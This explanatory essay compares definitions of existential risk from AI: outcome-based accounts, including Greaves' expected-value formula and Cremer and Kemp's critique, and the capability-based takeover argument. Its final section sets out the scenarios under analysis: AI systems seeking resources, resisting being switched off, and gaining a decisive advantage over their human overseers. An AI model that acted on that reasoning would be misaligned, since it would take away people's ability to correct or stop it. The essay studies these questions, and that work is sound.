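# Is existential risk from AI a matter of machine intelligence or of ungoverned scale? Competing definitions and tests of harm

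## What the definition claims, and the terms needed to judge it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or another disaster from which humanity never recovers. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces the worry back to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler alluded to machines dominating humanity. The mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Irving J. Good later raised it too, as did the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned in 2002 that people might give the first superintelligent machine goals that lead it to annihilate them.

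Existential risk from AI gained wide public attention in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI laboratories to "pause giant AI experiments". Two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recounts. The debate intensified again in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The journalist Franzen (2026) replied in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that he worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress and kill each other.

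In most of this history, the danger comes from a machine more intelligent than its makers. Under a rival definition, existential risk from AI is irreversible harm to civilisation that people cause by deploying AI widely without adequate governance, and machine intelligence is not the danger. No single text appears to state the whole definition. Different authors hold different parts of it, and some who seem to support it would reject much of it.

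### Four claims in one sentence

The definition contains four claims, and each could be true while others are false.

- The outcome claim: the harm that matters is irreversible harm to civilisation.
- The scale claim: the cause of that harm is the wide deployment of AI.
- The governance claim: wide deployment becomes dangerous when a society lacks institutions able to notice, limit and correct harm in time.
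- The intelligence claim: machine intelligence is not itself the danger.

The outcome claim is the least contested. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, defines existential risks in much the same way, as threats from which humanity could never recover its full potential. But the word "irreversible" does not specify how large the harm must be, since the permanent loss of a language, for example, need not destroy a society's future.

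The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made an early version of the scale claim in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, written in the spring of 2023. He coined "MAI risk" for the danger from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely deployed, and contrasted it with the danger from superintelligent machines beyond human control. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar but narrower claim about control. They argue that systems well short of human ability across the board can still be hard to control "when deployed at sufficient scale or connected to consequential decisions", but state that inadequate control does not by itself establish a catastrophe.

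Expert opinion gives the governance claim some support. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 experts, describes governance failure as a direct cause of other harms, especially races between developers and unsafe deployment. But if "adequate" governance just means whatever governance would have prevented the harm, then every catastrophe shows that governance was inadequate, and the claim is true by definition. The claim is empirical only if an observer could judge the institutions before the harm occurs.

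The intelligence claim is the hardest of the four to pin down, because people use the same words for at least three different ideas. The mildest is that intelligence is not enough. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that a system may excel at mathematics or software and still have little influence outside the setting where people use it, unless it also has access to tools, permission to act and time to act. A second idea is that the machine need not turn on anyone. The physicist Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence would confer, whether or not a "rogue" system escapes control. Nielsen therefore does not treat a machine's hostile aims as central, but does treat very high capability as the source of the danger. The strongest idea, which the disputed definition needs, is that the danger does not depend on AI becoming highly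 capable at all.

Few authors commit to the strong idea without reservation. Marcus comes close when he writes that "the critical variable is not intelligence but power", and gives the example of a single idiot with the nuclear codes. But he was writing about the near term, and added that future systems might be harder to control than current ones. He also conceded that the disasters he had in mind might not wipe out humanity. So he asserts the scale claim, holds the intelligence claim only for now, and does not rest his case on irreversible harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, reject scenarios in which AI improves explosively within a short time, and so rule out one way intelligence could be the danger. They also decline to predict what comes after the period they describe.

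The scale claim and the intelligence claim are easy to confuse. If wide deployment is the only cause of the harm, intelligence is not a cause. But if wide deployment is one of several causes, anyone who wants to rule out intelligence needs a separate argument.

### Extinction, catastrophe and systemic risk

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a think tank, observed that people discussing AI use "catastrophic" and "existential" risk inconsistently and sometimes interchangeably. Four terms for very bad outcomes need to be distinguished.

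Extinction is the narrowest term and means that no human being is left alive. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be an example. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a disaster that killed billions would not count if anyone survived. Because people live in so many different places and circumstances, an argument for extinction has to explain how the harm would reach all of them.

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or destroys most of the value its future could have had, and an existential risk is the possibility of one. The formal definitions by Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord both include outcomes that people survive, such as a collapse after which the survivors can never rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki count three outcomes as existential catastrophes: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live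 on, perhaps comfortably, but have no meaningful influence over civilisation's course and no realistic way to regain it.

A global catastrophe does serious harm worldwide, whether or not recovery is possible, so existential catastrophes are a subset. The influenza pandemic of 1918, for example, was a global catastrophe that killed 50 to 100 million people, but civilisation carried on. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" more narrowly, for disasters that affect roughly 10% of the world's population and still allow eventual recovery. On their usage, existential risks are a separate category, one level more severe.

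A systemic risk is one that spreads through connected institutions or markets, whatever the size of the harm. Kasirzadeh's examples are a small trading error that sets off a chain of automated responses in financial markets and a power station failure that cascades through the grid. Grey and Segerie extend the term to nearly any harm that arises from AI's integration into society and that no single actor intended, including mass unemployment. EU law gives it a narrower meaning for AI models. A systemic failure can be as limited as an afternoon of losses on a stock exchange, so calling a risk systemic leaves open whether it is existential.

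A U.S. federal statute of December 2022 limits existential risk to the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction". It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Most philosophers in the field count a permanent collapse with survivors as an existential catastrophe, but under the statute it is only a global catastrophic risk. The disputed definition, which includes irreversible harm to civilisation, is also much broader than the statute's definition of existential risk.

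### What the word "risk" refers to

Kasirzadeh distinguishes four senses of "risk" and gives an example of each. It can mean an unwanted event that may occur, as in the claim that power-seeking AI systems pose a major existential risk. It can mean the cause of such an event, as in "insufficient testing is a significant risk". It can mean the event's probability, as in a 5% risk that a language model answers a question wrongly. Or it can mean an expected cost, the probability multiplied by the size of the loss. If a model has a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice and the average liability claim is \$500,000, the risk in this last sense is \$5,000 per consultation.

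People who use the disputed definition tend to switch between two ordinary meanings of "risk", an event and the cause of that event. In the full definition, the risk is an event, irreversible harm, brought about by ungoverned deployment. In argument, people shorten this to "the existential risk is ungoverned scale", which uses "risk" to mean the cause. This switch changes the meaning of "machine intelligence is not the risk". The sentence is trivially true if a risk is an event, since intelligence is a property of a system and nobody took it for an event. But if a risk is a cause, the sentence is a large claim about how catastrophes happen, and it needs evidence. A listener can accept the trivial claim and be taken to have agreed to the large one.

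The same slide happens among those who fear intelligent machines. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what exactly the hazard is when people call "AI" the risk, and uses a formula familiar from the study of disasters:

$$R = H \times E \times V$$

Here $H$ is the probability of a hazard, $E$ is the exposure, or the value of what the hazard threatens, and $V$ is the vulnerability of that thing to the hazard. In one common story, AI makes it easier to design a virus that then kills everyone. Benthall replies that the hazard is the virus. If such a virus is feasible, someone may build it a little later without AI, so the sensible response includes public health institutions and liability for anyone who makes one. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential governing the drivers of global and existential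 catastrophes* (2023) makes a similar distinction. Its reviewers identified 10 of 302 known hazards as able to escalate globally. They listed AI and climate change separately, as processes that can create, modify or amplify other hazards.

Benthall's point is a good reason to say which step in the causal chain one means, but it does not rule out AI as a cause, because a cause can work through an intermediate step. How much AI matters depends on how much sooner, or how much more likely, it makes the arrival of the virus.

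His formula also helps clarify the disputed definition. Wide deployment raises exposure, because more of what people value depends on AI systems. Missing governance raises vulnerability. Capability mostly affects the hazard, which is what a system could do if it failed or someone misused it. Since the three factors multiply, a rise in any of them raises the risk, so it makes little sense on this model to call one factor the whole cause.

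Probability is also distinct from cause and outcome. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a probability, and on its own it is compatible with either account of the cause. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a low estimated chance of recovery does not establish that a collapse is irreversible, just as a low chance of survival is not itself extinction.

### Two meanings of "scale"

In AI research, "scale" often means training scale, the amount of computation used to build a model. The "giant" experiments in the 2023 letter were giant in this sense. Grey and Segerie describe how more computation and data, along with better algorithms, have consistently improved what models can do. Training scale is therefore a rough proxy for capability, but it does not measure how many people use the model.

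Deployment scale is how many people, institutions and decisions depend on AI systems. Marcus had this in mind, and he named two parts of it, the number of users and the software's access to the world. One can be large while the other is small. A chatbot may have a hundred million users but only be able to answer them, while a program with one customer may control a power grid.

The disputed definition makes sense only if "scale" means deployment scale. If it meant training scale, the definition would come close to contradicting itself, because the danger would come from what makes models more capable but not from capability itself. A laboratory could train an enormous model and never release it, which gives high training scale and almost no deployment scale, while a small, cheap model used in every bank would be the reverse. Real cases are seldom this clear, because companies have good reason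 to adopt the models that work best, so evidence of harm from widely used AI may also be evidence about capability.

A third use of "scale" refers to the size of the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) concludes that AI changes the "speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist". This can be mistaken for an endorsement of the scale claim, but a highly capable system with few users could enlarge a risk as surely as a mediocre one with many.

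### Outcome tests, causal claims and four test cases

An outcome test determines what counts as the harm, and a causal claim identifies what brings it about. Grey and Segerie separate the two by classifying AI risks both by severity, from harm to individuals up to existential catastrophe, and by cause. The causes are misuse by people, misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and the systemic effects of AI's spread through society. Kasirzadeh also separates outcome from cause, describing two paths to the same outcome. The "decisive" path runs through one abrupt event. On the "accumulative" path, smaller harms build up and interact until a trigger causes an irrecoverable collapse.

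The distinction affects even the arithmetic. Let $E$ now stand for any of Sienicki and Sienicki's three endpoints, $C$ for a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and $Q$ for the chance of avoiding all three endpoints once that catastrophe has happened. Their account of the total probability is then

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ without } C)$$

The first term covers disasters from which humanity fails to recover. The second covers existential outcomes that occur without such a disaster, for instance through a gradual and permanent loss of human influence. An analyst who looks only for catastrophes treats the second term as zero, and so counts an outcome as existential only if a catastrophe causes it.

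The disputed definition joins an outcome test (irreversible harm to civilisation) to a causal claim (wide deployment without governance). Evidence against either leaves the other standing. Four imagined cases make it possible to examine the parts separately:

- Abrupt takeover: a highly capable AI system escapes its developers' control and seizes power over humanity within a short time, as in the chain from intelligence explosion to lethal misalignment that El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, traces to Good and Bostrom.
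- Slow transfer: people and institutions hand over one decision after another to AI systems, each time for a sensible reason, until nobody can take the decisions back.
- Worldwide dictatorship: a human ruler or ruling group uses AI for surveillance and force, and governs the whole world with it.
- Month-long failure: one AI model on which much of the economy depends stops working properly everywhere at once, and engineers need a month to restore it.

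## The standard view: lost potential, whatever the cause

Three of the four imagined cases (the abrupt takeover, the slow transfer and the worldwide dictatorship) could leave humanity with almost nothing of the future it might have had. Most researchers of existential risk use definitions that count such a loss as an existential catastrophe, whatever causes it. The same test applies to an asteroid, an engineered virus, a brilliant machine and a badly governed network of mediocre machines.

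### An outcome with many possible causes

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, while genocide is a local, terminal one. Terminal risks include death, but also outcomes such as a lifetime prison sentence, which radically reduces a person's potential to live the life they aspire to. Existential risks are the global, terminal ones, where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

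This standard is hard to meet. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, though he added that "endurable" did not mean acceptable.

He also counted slow disasters as existential risks. Besides "bangs", which are sudden extinctions, he described "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation drifts gradually and irrevocably until almost nothing people value remains. The slow transfer of decisions to AI systems resembles a whimper.

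Bostrom's list of possible bangs is a good argument for keeping causes out of the definition. In 2002 he ranked them roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living, and badly programmed superintelligence. He also included "something unforeseen", because the list might be incomplete. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) wrote that biotechnology and advanced AI might pose much greater risks in the coming century than climate change or nuclear war. If the definition had named Bostrom's top-ranked cause, researchers would have had to rewrite it or find another term for the same outcome when AI caused it.

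A definition that doesn't specify causes also makes it easier to compare different dangers. A government deciding between asteroid defence and AI regulation can ask how much each would reduce the chance of the same outcome. People who disagree about AI can agree on what would count as the disaster before they argue about what would cause it. That agreement is harder to reach if the definition requires ungoverned deployment, because it might then exclude a system that escaped from a laboratory and killed everyone before anyone had deployed it.

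Causes still matter, because anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe has to know how it could happen. But on the standard view, that is a question for evidence, and the evidence can change without changing the meaning of "existential risk."

### A dictatorship with a slight chance of escape

The word "permanently" is hard to apply when nobody can be sure that a loss is permanent. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) explores this problem with two imagined dictatorships.

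In one scenario that Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion, with no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone dies. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think that most of the damage came with the takeover, since after that something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually. If "existential catastrophe" meant only extinction, however, the catastrophe would be the eruption. They also tested the case against Bostrom's revised 2013 definition, which covers "premature extinction" and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable development. On that definition the takeover is the catastrophe, as they think it should be.

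In the other case, humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime, so it is unclear whether the takeover meets the 2013 definition. If it does not, the term leaves out an event that people have the same reasons to avoid. If it does, and humanity later escapes, a supposedly permanent loss was only temporary. The problem arises, they concluded, because "potential isn't binary", and the takeover greatly reduces humanity's potential without eliminating it.

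They therefore proposed calling an event an existential catastrophe if it destroys "a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability, where "value" is whatever people care about and want in the world. On this definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe as soon as it happens, even if humanity later escapes. If the regime later makes escape impossible, that is a second existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value disappears. A successful escape would be the reverse, an "existential eucatastrophe", after J.R.R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

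Five years later Ord went back to the language of potential, and defined existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He included extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and dystopias that lock people into "a failed world with no way back". He left out new dark ages from which humanity could recover, terrible as they would be.

Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes other passages of the book that make the definition broader than it first looks. Ord counts a collapse as an existential catastrophe even if "some remote chance of recovery" remains, and he deliberately leaves the threshold vague. He also accepts that the decisive moment may come long before the suffering, as it would if people alive now made a distant climate disaster all but inevitable. Permanently giving up further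 technological progress would also qualify, even without a visible disaster, if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present condition. Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child may not suffer at the time but loses much of the life they could have had.

### Why extinction is too narrow and hindsight misleads

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves examines these definitions in more detail. She starts with the simplest, the extinction of the human species, and refines it step by step. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. Human extinction also need not be a catastrophe if our descendants evolve into a different species, or leave an uninhabitable Earth to live equally good lives elsewhere. Her refined definition is the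 "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

On the standard view, the replacement of humanity by AI need not be an existential catastrophe. Greaves argues that, from an impartial point of view, it might not be one if the successors were as intelligent and sentient as people. Even AI without feelings might be an acceptable successor if it created many other beings whose lives went well. The loss of human control in the abrupt takeover is therefore not enough to make it an existential catastrophe, because that also depends on what kind of future follows. Someone who thinks the survival of human beings in particular matters will reject this reasoning, but that is a disagreement about value, not about how AI works.

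Even the repaired definition leaves out a collapse from which the survivors never rebuild, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support but does not hasten extinction. Such outcomes could be about as bad as extinction. Greaves therefore defines an existential catastrophe as any event roughly as bad as premature extinction, or worse.

Measuring an event's badness with hindsight, by how much of the value of humanity's future it actually destroyed, creates two problems. First, people living under a new world dictatorship could not be sure whether an existential catastrophe had occurred, because they could not be sure how long the regime would last. Second, trivial acts could count as existential catastrophes. Helping a stranger cross the road would be one if the small delay affected who met whom and which children were born, and this led a century later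 to a permanent totalitarian takeover.

Greaves finds this verdict strange but not obviously harmful. Refusing to help was equally likely to lead to disaster, so the verdict gives nobody a reason to stop helping people across roads. She considers two ways to avoid it. The first is to count only the harm that belongs to the event itself, as the deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami belong to the tsunami. But this would exclude extinction too, because most of the loss from extinction is the future that would have followed. The second is to require a predictable connection between the event and the loss. This already depends on what people could have expected beforehand, so she thinks it may be more natural to use expected value directly.

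### The formula

On the version that Greaves prefers, an event $C$ is an existential catastrophe if

$$E[V,p] - E[V,p_C] > \alpha\,\bigl(E[V,p] - E[V,p_X]\bigr)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $V$ is the value of each possible future.
- $p$ is the set of probabilities that a particular observer's evidence supports at a particular time.
- $E[V,p]$ is the expected value of the future, given those probabilities.
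- $p_C$ is the set of probabilities that results from supposing that $C$ happens.
- $X$ is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity, and $p_X$ is the corresponding set of probabilities.
- $\alpha$ is a large fraction below 1. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

The left side is the expected value that $C$ removes. The bracket on the right is the expected value that extinction would remove, which is the formula's measure of what humanity's future is worth. Both sides are differences, so the choice of zero on the scale of value does not matter. Adding 1,000 to the value of every possible future would leave both sides unchanged.

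Greaves illustrates the need for probabilities with a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out. There is about a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it. She gives no values, but simple ones show how the formula works. Let a free future be worth 100, a lasting dictatorship 5 and extinction 0, and suppose that before the takeover a free future was certain. After the takeover, the expected value is

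$$0.99 \times 5 + 0.01 \times 100 = 5.95$$

The loss is 94.05. The takeover therefore counts as an existential catastrophe with $\alpha = 0.5$, where the threshold is 50, and also with $\alpha = 0.9$, where it is 90. The best possible future is still worth 100, but it has become very unlikely.

The choice of $\alpha$ matters more as the chance of escape rises. With a 10% chance, the expected value would be 14.5 and the loss 85.5, which counts as an existential catastrophe if $\alpha$ is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9. The takeover would no longer count when the chance of escape reached about 47% at an $\alpha$ of 0.5, or a little over 5% at 0.9. Greaves thinks it is appropriate to leave $\alpha$ vague, since the ordinary idea of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

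The month-long failure of a widely used AI model would not come close to either threshold if the economy recovered and the future remained almost as promising as before. The slow transfer is harder to classify. Suppose people hand over control in ten steps, and each step removes 9 points of expected value from a future initially worth 100. With $\alpha = 0.5$, no single step is an existential catastrophe, not even the last, which removes 9 of the remaining 19 points. Together the steps remove 90 points, so the transfer counts as an existential catastrophe only if one treats the whole process as a single event.

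### Causing a disaster and revealing one

The formula also depends on how $p$ becomes $p_C$. If $C$ is extinction, $p_C$ can't be found by seeing how the observer's probabilities change after $C$ happens, because no observer would be left. Greaves therefore considers two ways to calculate $p_C$ from $p$.

The more familiar way is conditioning, which discards every possible world in which $C$ does not happen and scales up the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. This gives what one should believe on learning that $C$ has happened. To find what one should expect $C$ to bring about, the alternative, which philosophers call imaging, moves the probability of each world without $C$ to the worlds that would have come about if $C$ had happened there.

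These can differ, as Greaves shows with a case called "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for most people. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows this. Let $D$ be the event that everyone else finds out. Intuitively, the existential catastrophe was the takeover, and $D$ merely reveals it.

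To illustrate the difference, suppose that before the discovery, public evidence supports a 10% chance that the regime is permanent, and that a permanent regime is worth 5 and recovery 100, for an expected value of 90.5. Conditioning on $D$ makes permanence almost certain, so the expected value falls to about 5 and the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. Imaging on $D$ leaves the chance of permanence at 10%, because finding out about a permanent regime does not make it permanent. In the other 90% of cases, people would have found misleading evidence. The expected value therefore stays at 90.5, and the discovery does not count as an existential catastrophe.

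Greaves does not think that conditioning would lead to bad policy, since people could hardly make bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. But she prefers to separate evidence of a catastrophe from the catastrophe itself. With AI, for example, a test may produce terrifying evidence that nobody can correct a widely deployed system, but the test did not cause that problem.

Even with imaging, the verdict can depend on how much the description of the event includes. Suppose one evaluates "a dictatorship takes over" with the evidence available to the public before the takeover. If that evidence supports only a 10% chance that such a regime would be permanent, the expected value falls from 100 to 90.5, and the takeover does not count. It does count if one describes the event as "a dictatorship takes over and makes itself permanent", because the expected value then falls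 to 5.

Objective chances avoid this problem. In the "Secret lock-in" case, the takeover lowers the objective chance of recovery whether or not anyone knows about it, and the discovery lowers it no further. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind. Greaves takes this option seriously, provided the chances are based on an ordinary description of the world, as when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. She leans towards evidential probabilities because it is unclear whether psychology, social science or some other level of description should supply the objective chances.

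Basing the probabilities on evidence also has a drawback. If everyone has known about a permanent dictatorship since 2010, supposing in 2023 that it happened changes no probabilities, so the dictatorship seems not to have been a catastrophe. One answer Greaves offers is to judge the event by the evidence people had before it happened.

### What "potential" means

Bostrom and Ord write about potential rather than expected value. Greaves considers three readings of "potential" and argues that the two concepts are equivalent once "potential" is defined precisely.

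Suppose that humanity's potential is the value of the best future that remains possible. Then the dictatorship that humanity has a slim chance of escaping destroys no potential, because a future worth 100 is still possible. Even extinction might not destroy any, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity. We could count only realistic possibilities, but deciding which ones are realistic requires probabilities. A definition that uses both the probability and the value of each future is already close to one based on expected value.

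On the remaining reading, potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Ord also considered this reading, but Greaves rejects it, since many of the scenarios that worry people do so because they do not expect humanity to act well. This objection applies especially to the disputed definition of AI risk, because assuming that everybody will govern AI wisely removes the danger of ungoverned AI from the calculation.

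Greaves ends up defining an existential catastrophe as something that permanently removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She includes permanence to focus on the cases people worry about. She mentions that the definition could also require a particular source, such as badly managed technology, but this would make it somewhat less simple and less broad.

### Whether the definition depends on a particular morality

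The formula measures every disaster against extinction, so it works only if premature extinction would be very bad. On the total view in population ethics, it would be, because the value of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, and extinction would prevent an enormous amount of welfare. This is less clear on "person-affecting" views, on which only effects on particular people matter, because people who never exist do not lose anything. The badness of extinction is also less clear if preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, or if animals would be better off without humans.

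For someone who thinks extinction would be an improvement, the formula gives absurd results. Suppose humanity's future is worth 10 less than extinction. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the right side of the formula is −5. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, which is greater than −5, so it counts as an existential catastrophe.

Greaves acknowledges that her definitions pick out very bad events only if premature extinction is enormously bad. The total view is not the only reason to think it is, but people who disagree would need a different benchmark, and she leaves open what it should be. She points out that they may still want a term for disasters on this scale, and would probably apply it to a permanent totalitarian takeover.

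A broader criticism came from within the field. Cremer and Kemp were working at research centres on existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge when they posted an earlier version of *Democratising Risk* in December 2021. In the 2024 version, they argue that the leading definitions carry the moral outlook of a small and powerful group. They call this outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines total utilitarianism, which aims to maximise total well-being, with transhumanism, which values moving beyond present human biology, and strong longtermism, which often gives the far future priority over the present.

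The charge is strongest against Bostrom. In his 2013 paper, he counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a nuclear war that kills everyone in the same category as a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. They suspect that few people would agree. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism. They accept that an uncommon moral view may be correct, but they worry that a small group's view could shape decisions that affect everyone.

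The later definitions look more neutral because they let anyone decide what "value" or "potential" includes. Cremer and Kemp think this can make matters worse, because a researcher may give these words a meaning without noticing. They cite Ord, who treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an unrecoverable collapse. They object that he does not explain why this would be a loss for people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality.

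Ord responds to uncertainty about values by proposing that humanity first reduce existential risk and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify the threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what it is. They grant that people with very different values could agree to avoid extinction, and that almost nobody would want to live through a nuclear winter, but they expect much more disagreement beyond such cases. Someone who thinks humanity's best future depends on advanced AI might regard a permanent ban on it as an existential catastrophe, while someone else might regard the ban as protection against one. Both could apply the formula correctly and still disagree, because they would start from different values.

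Cremer and Kemp also object that the definitions are too vague for a risk assessment that others could repeat, since they leave open how large the loss must be and how likely it must be to be permanent. The dictatorship with a 10% chance of escape supports their objection. The formula can help identify whether two assessors disagree over the probabilities, the values or $\alpha$.

They propose separating questions of fact from questions of value. Some researchers would study what contributes to global catastrophes and human extinction, while others would study how bad extinction would be and what kinds of society are worth having. This would reduce the common confusion between existential catastrophe and extinction. For example, Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and the media have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction.

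Greaves doubts that a definition free of value judgements would help much, and notes that nobody has produced one except in terms of extinction. But she suggests researchers could use the evaluative concept to decide which scenarios matter, such as a lock-in involving AI, and then analyse them in more neutral terms. In practice, this is close to what Cremer and Kemp want.

A definition that named a cause would have the same problem, because "irreversible harm to civilisation" still requires a judgement about what counts as harm. If AI systems made every important decision while humans lived in comfort, people would disagree about whether this was the end of human civilisation or its greatest success.

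## The capability view: the danger lies in what AI systems can do

Bostrom, Ord and Greaves define existential catastrophe without specifying its cause. The conventional view is that AI could cause one through its capabilities, meaning what a system can do when asked or when acting alone. The disputed definition rejects this view. In the best-known version of the view, AI systems quickly take control from humans. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists Bostrom, Ord, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith among those who have described such a takeover. Nielsen defends another version, in which the danger remains even if no machine ever escapes human control.

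### The takeover argument

The argument has four premises:

1. People will build AI systems that are much more capable than humans.
2. Intelligence and goals can come apart, so a very capable system may have goals that conflict with human interests.
3. Many different goals give a system reasons to gain resources and resist interference.
4. Humans could not correct or stop a system that acted on those reasons.

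If all four hold, humanity could permanently lose control of its future. The machine doesn't have to be conscious or hate anyone.

One reason to believe premise 1 is that AI could speed up its own development. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that systems of roughly human intelligence could help improve AI, and that each improvement could make the next come faster. They also doubt that the argument needs machines smarter than people, since millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy might also be able to destroy humanity. That version of the argument depends on wide deployment as well as capability.

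Premise 2 comes from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. The thesis only shows that a highly intelligent system could have harmful goals, so the argument also needs a reason to expect them. Cappelen and colleagues argue that AI companies want to sell AI workers, that a good worker promotes its employer's success, and that employers often conflict with each other. They therefore expect companies to build systems that pursue long-term goals for some people at the expense of others. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to come into conflict with particular people, but a weaker reason to expect conflict with humanity as a whole.

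Premise 3, the instrumental convergence thesis, is meant to fill this gap. A system pursuing almost any goal would do better with more resources, and would usually fail if someone switched it off. Kasirzadeh retells two thought experiments that illustrate this. In Bostrom's, a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible kills people so that they can't turn it off, or turns their bodies into paperclips. In the other, attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a system told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that whether a system gains anything from seeking power depends on its objective, its surroundings and the limits people place on it.

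Premise 4 is about relative strength. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let an AI system dominate the world completely. The model separates gaining this advantage from using it to cause a catastrophe, so a machine could have the power to end humanity without using it.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the balance between machines and their overseers as a gap:

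$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

$C_{\text{AI}}(t)$ stands for what AI systems can do at time $t$ that has serious consequences, and $C_{\text{control}}(t)$ for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, limit and interrupt those systems. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is only shorthand. Safeguards may still be adequate while the gap grows, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. Establishing premise 4 requires showing that the gap will become too large for anyone to intervene in time.

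### Which premise the critics deny

Cappelen and colleagues instead ask how humanity could survive. They describe four "survival stories", in each of which part of the takeover argument fails. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans it. Both stories make premise 1 false. In the alignment story, powerful systems exist but have no goal that would lead them to destroy humanity, so premises 2 and 3 do not lead to disaster. In the oversight story, some systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them, which makes premise 4 false.

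The best-known critics deny premise 1. Cappelen and colleagues name Marcus as a prominent proponent of the view that making language models larger cannot produce human-level general intelligence. They also cite older criticism by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake. Marcus's doubts fit his fear of mediocre AI, because if AI stays mediocre, any danger must come from how people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor deny only the explosive version of the premise.

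Cappelen and colleagues reply that the limits of language models may be better evidence about the next few decades than about the next few thousand years, since researchers may find other designs. They also consider the objection that "superintelligence" makes no sense because intelligence consists of separate abilities with no common scale. Bostrom answers this objection by imagining a being that thinks just as a human does, but a trillion times faster.

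The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon criticize premise 2, arguing that the takeover argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will outstrip humans concerns general intelligence, which would presumably include the ability to reflect on one's goals, while the orthogonality thesis concerns only skill at achieving whatever goal one has. If they are right, the argument cannot combine its first two premises. A defender can answer that skill at achieving goals is dangerous on its own, but then needs to show that a system could have enough of that skill to defeat humanity without questioning its goals.

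Some sceptics say premise 3 won't matter in practice because developers won't build machines with interests of their own. Nielsen thinks this is implausible because personal assistants, military robots and trading systems all work better when they can act independently, and the market rewards companies for building them that way.

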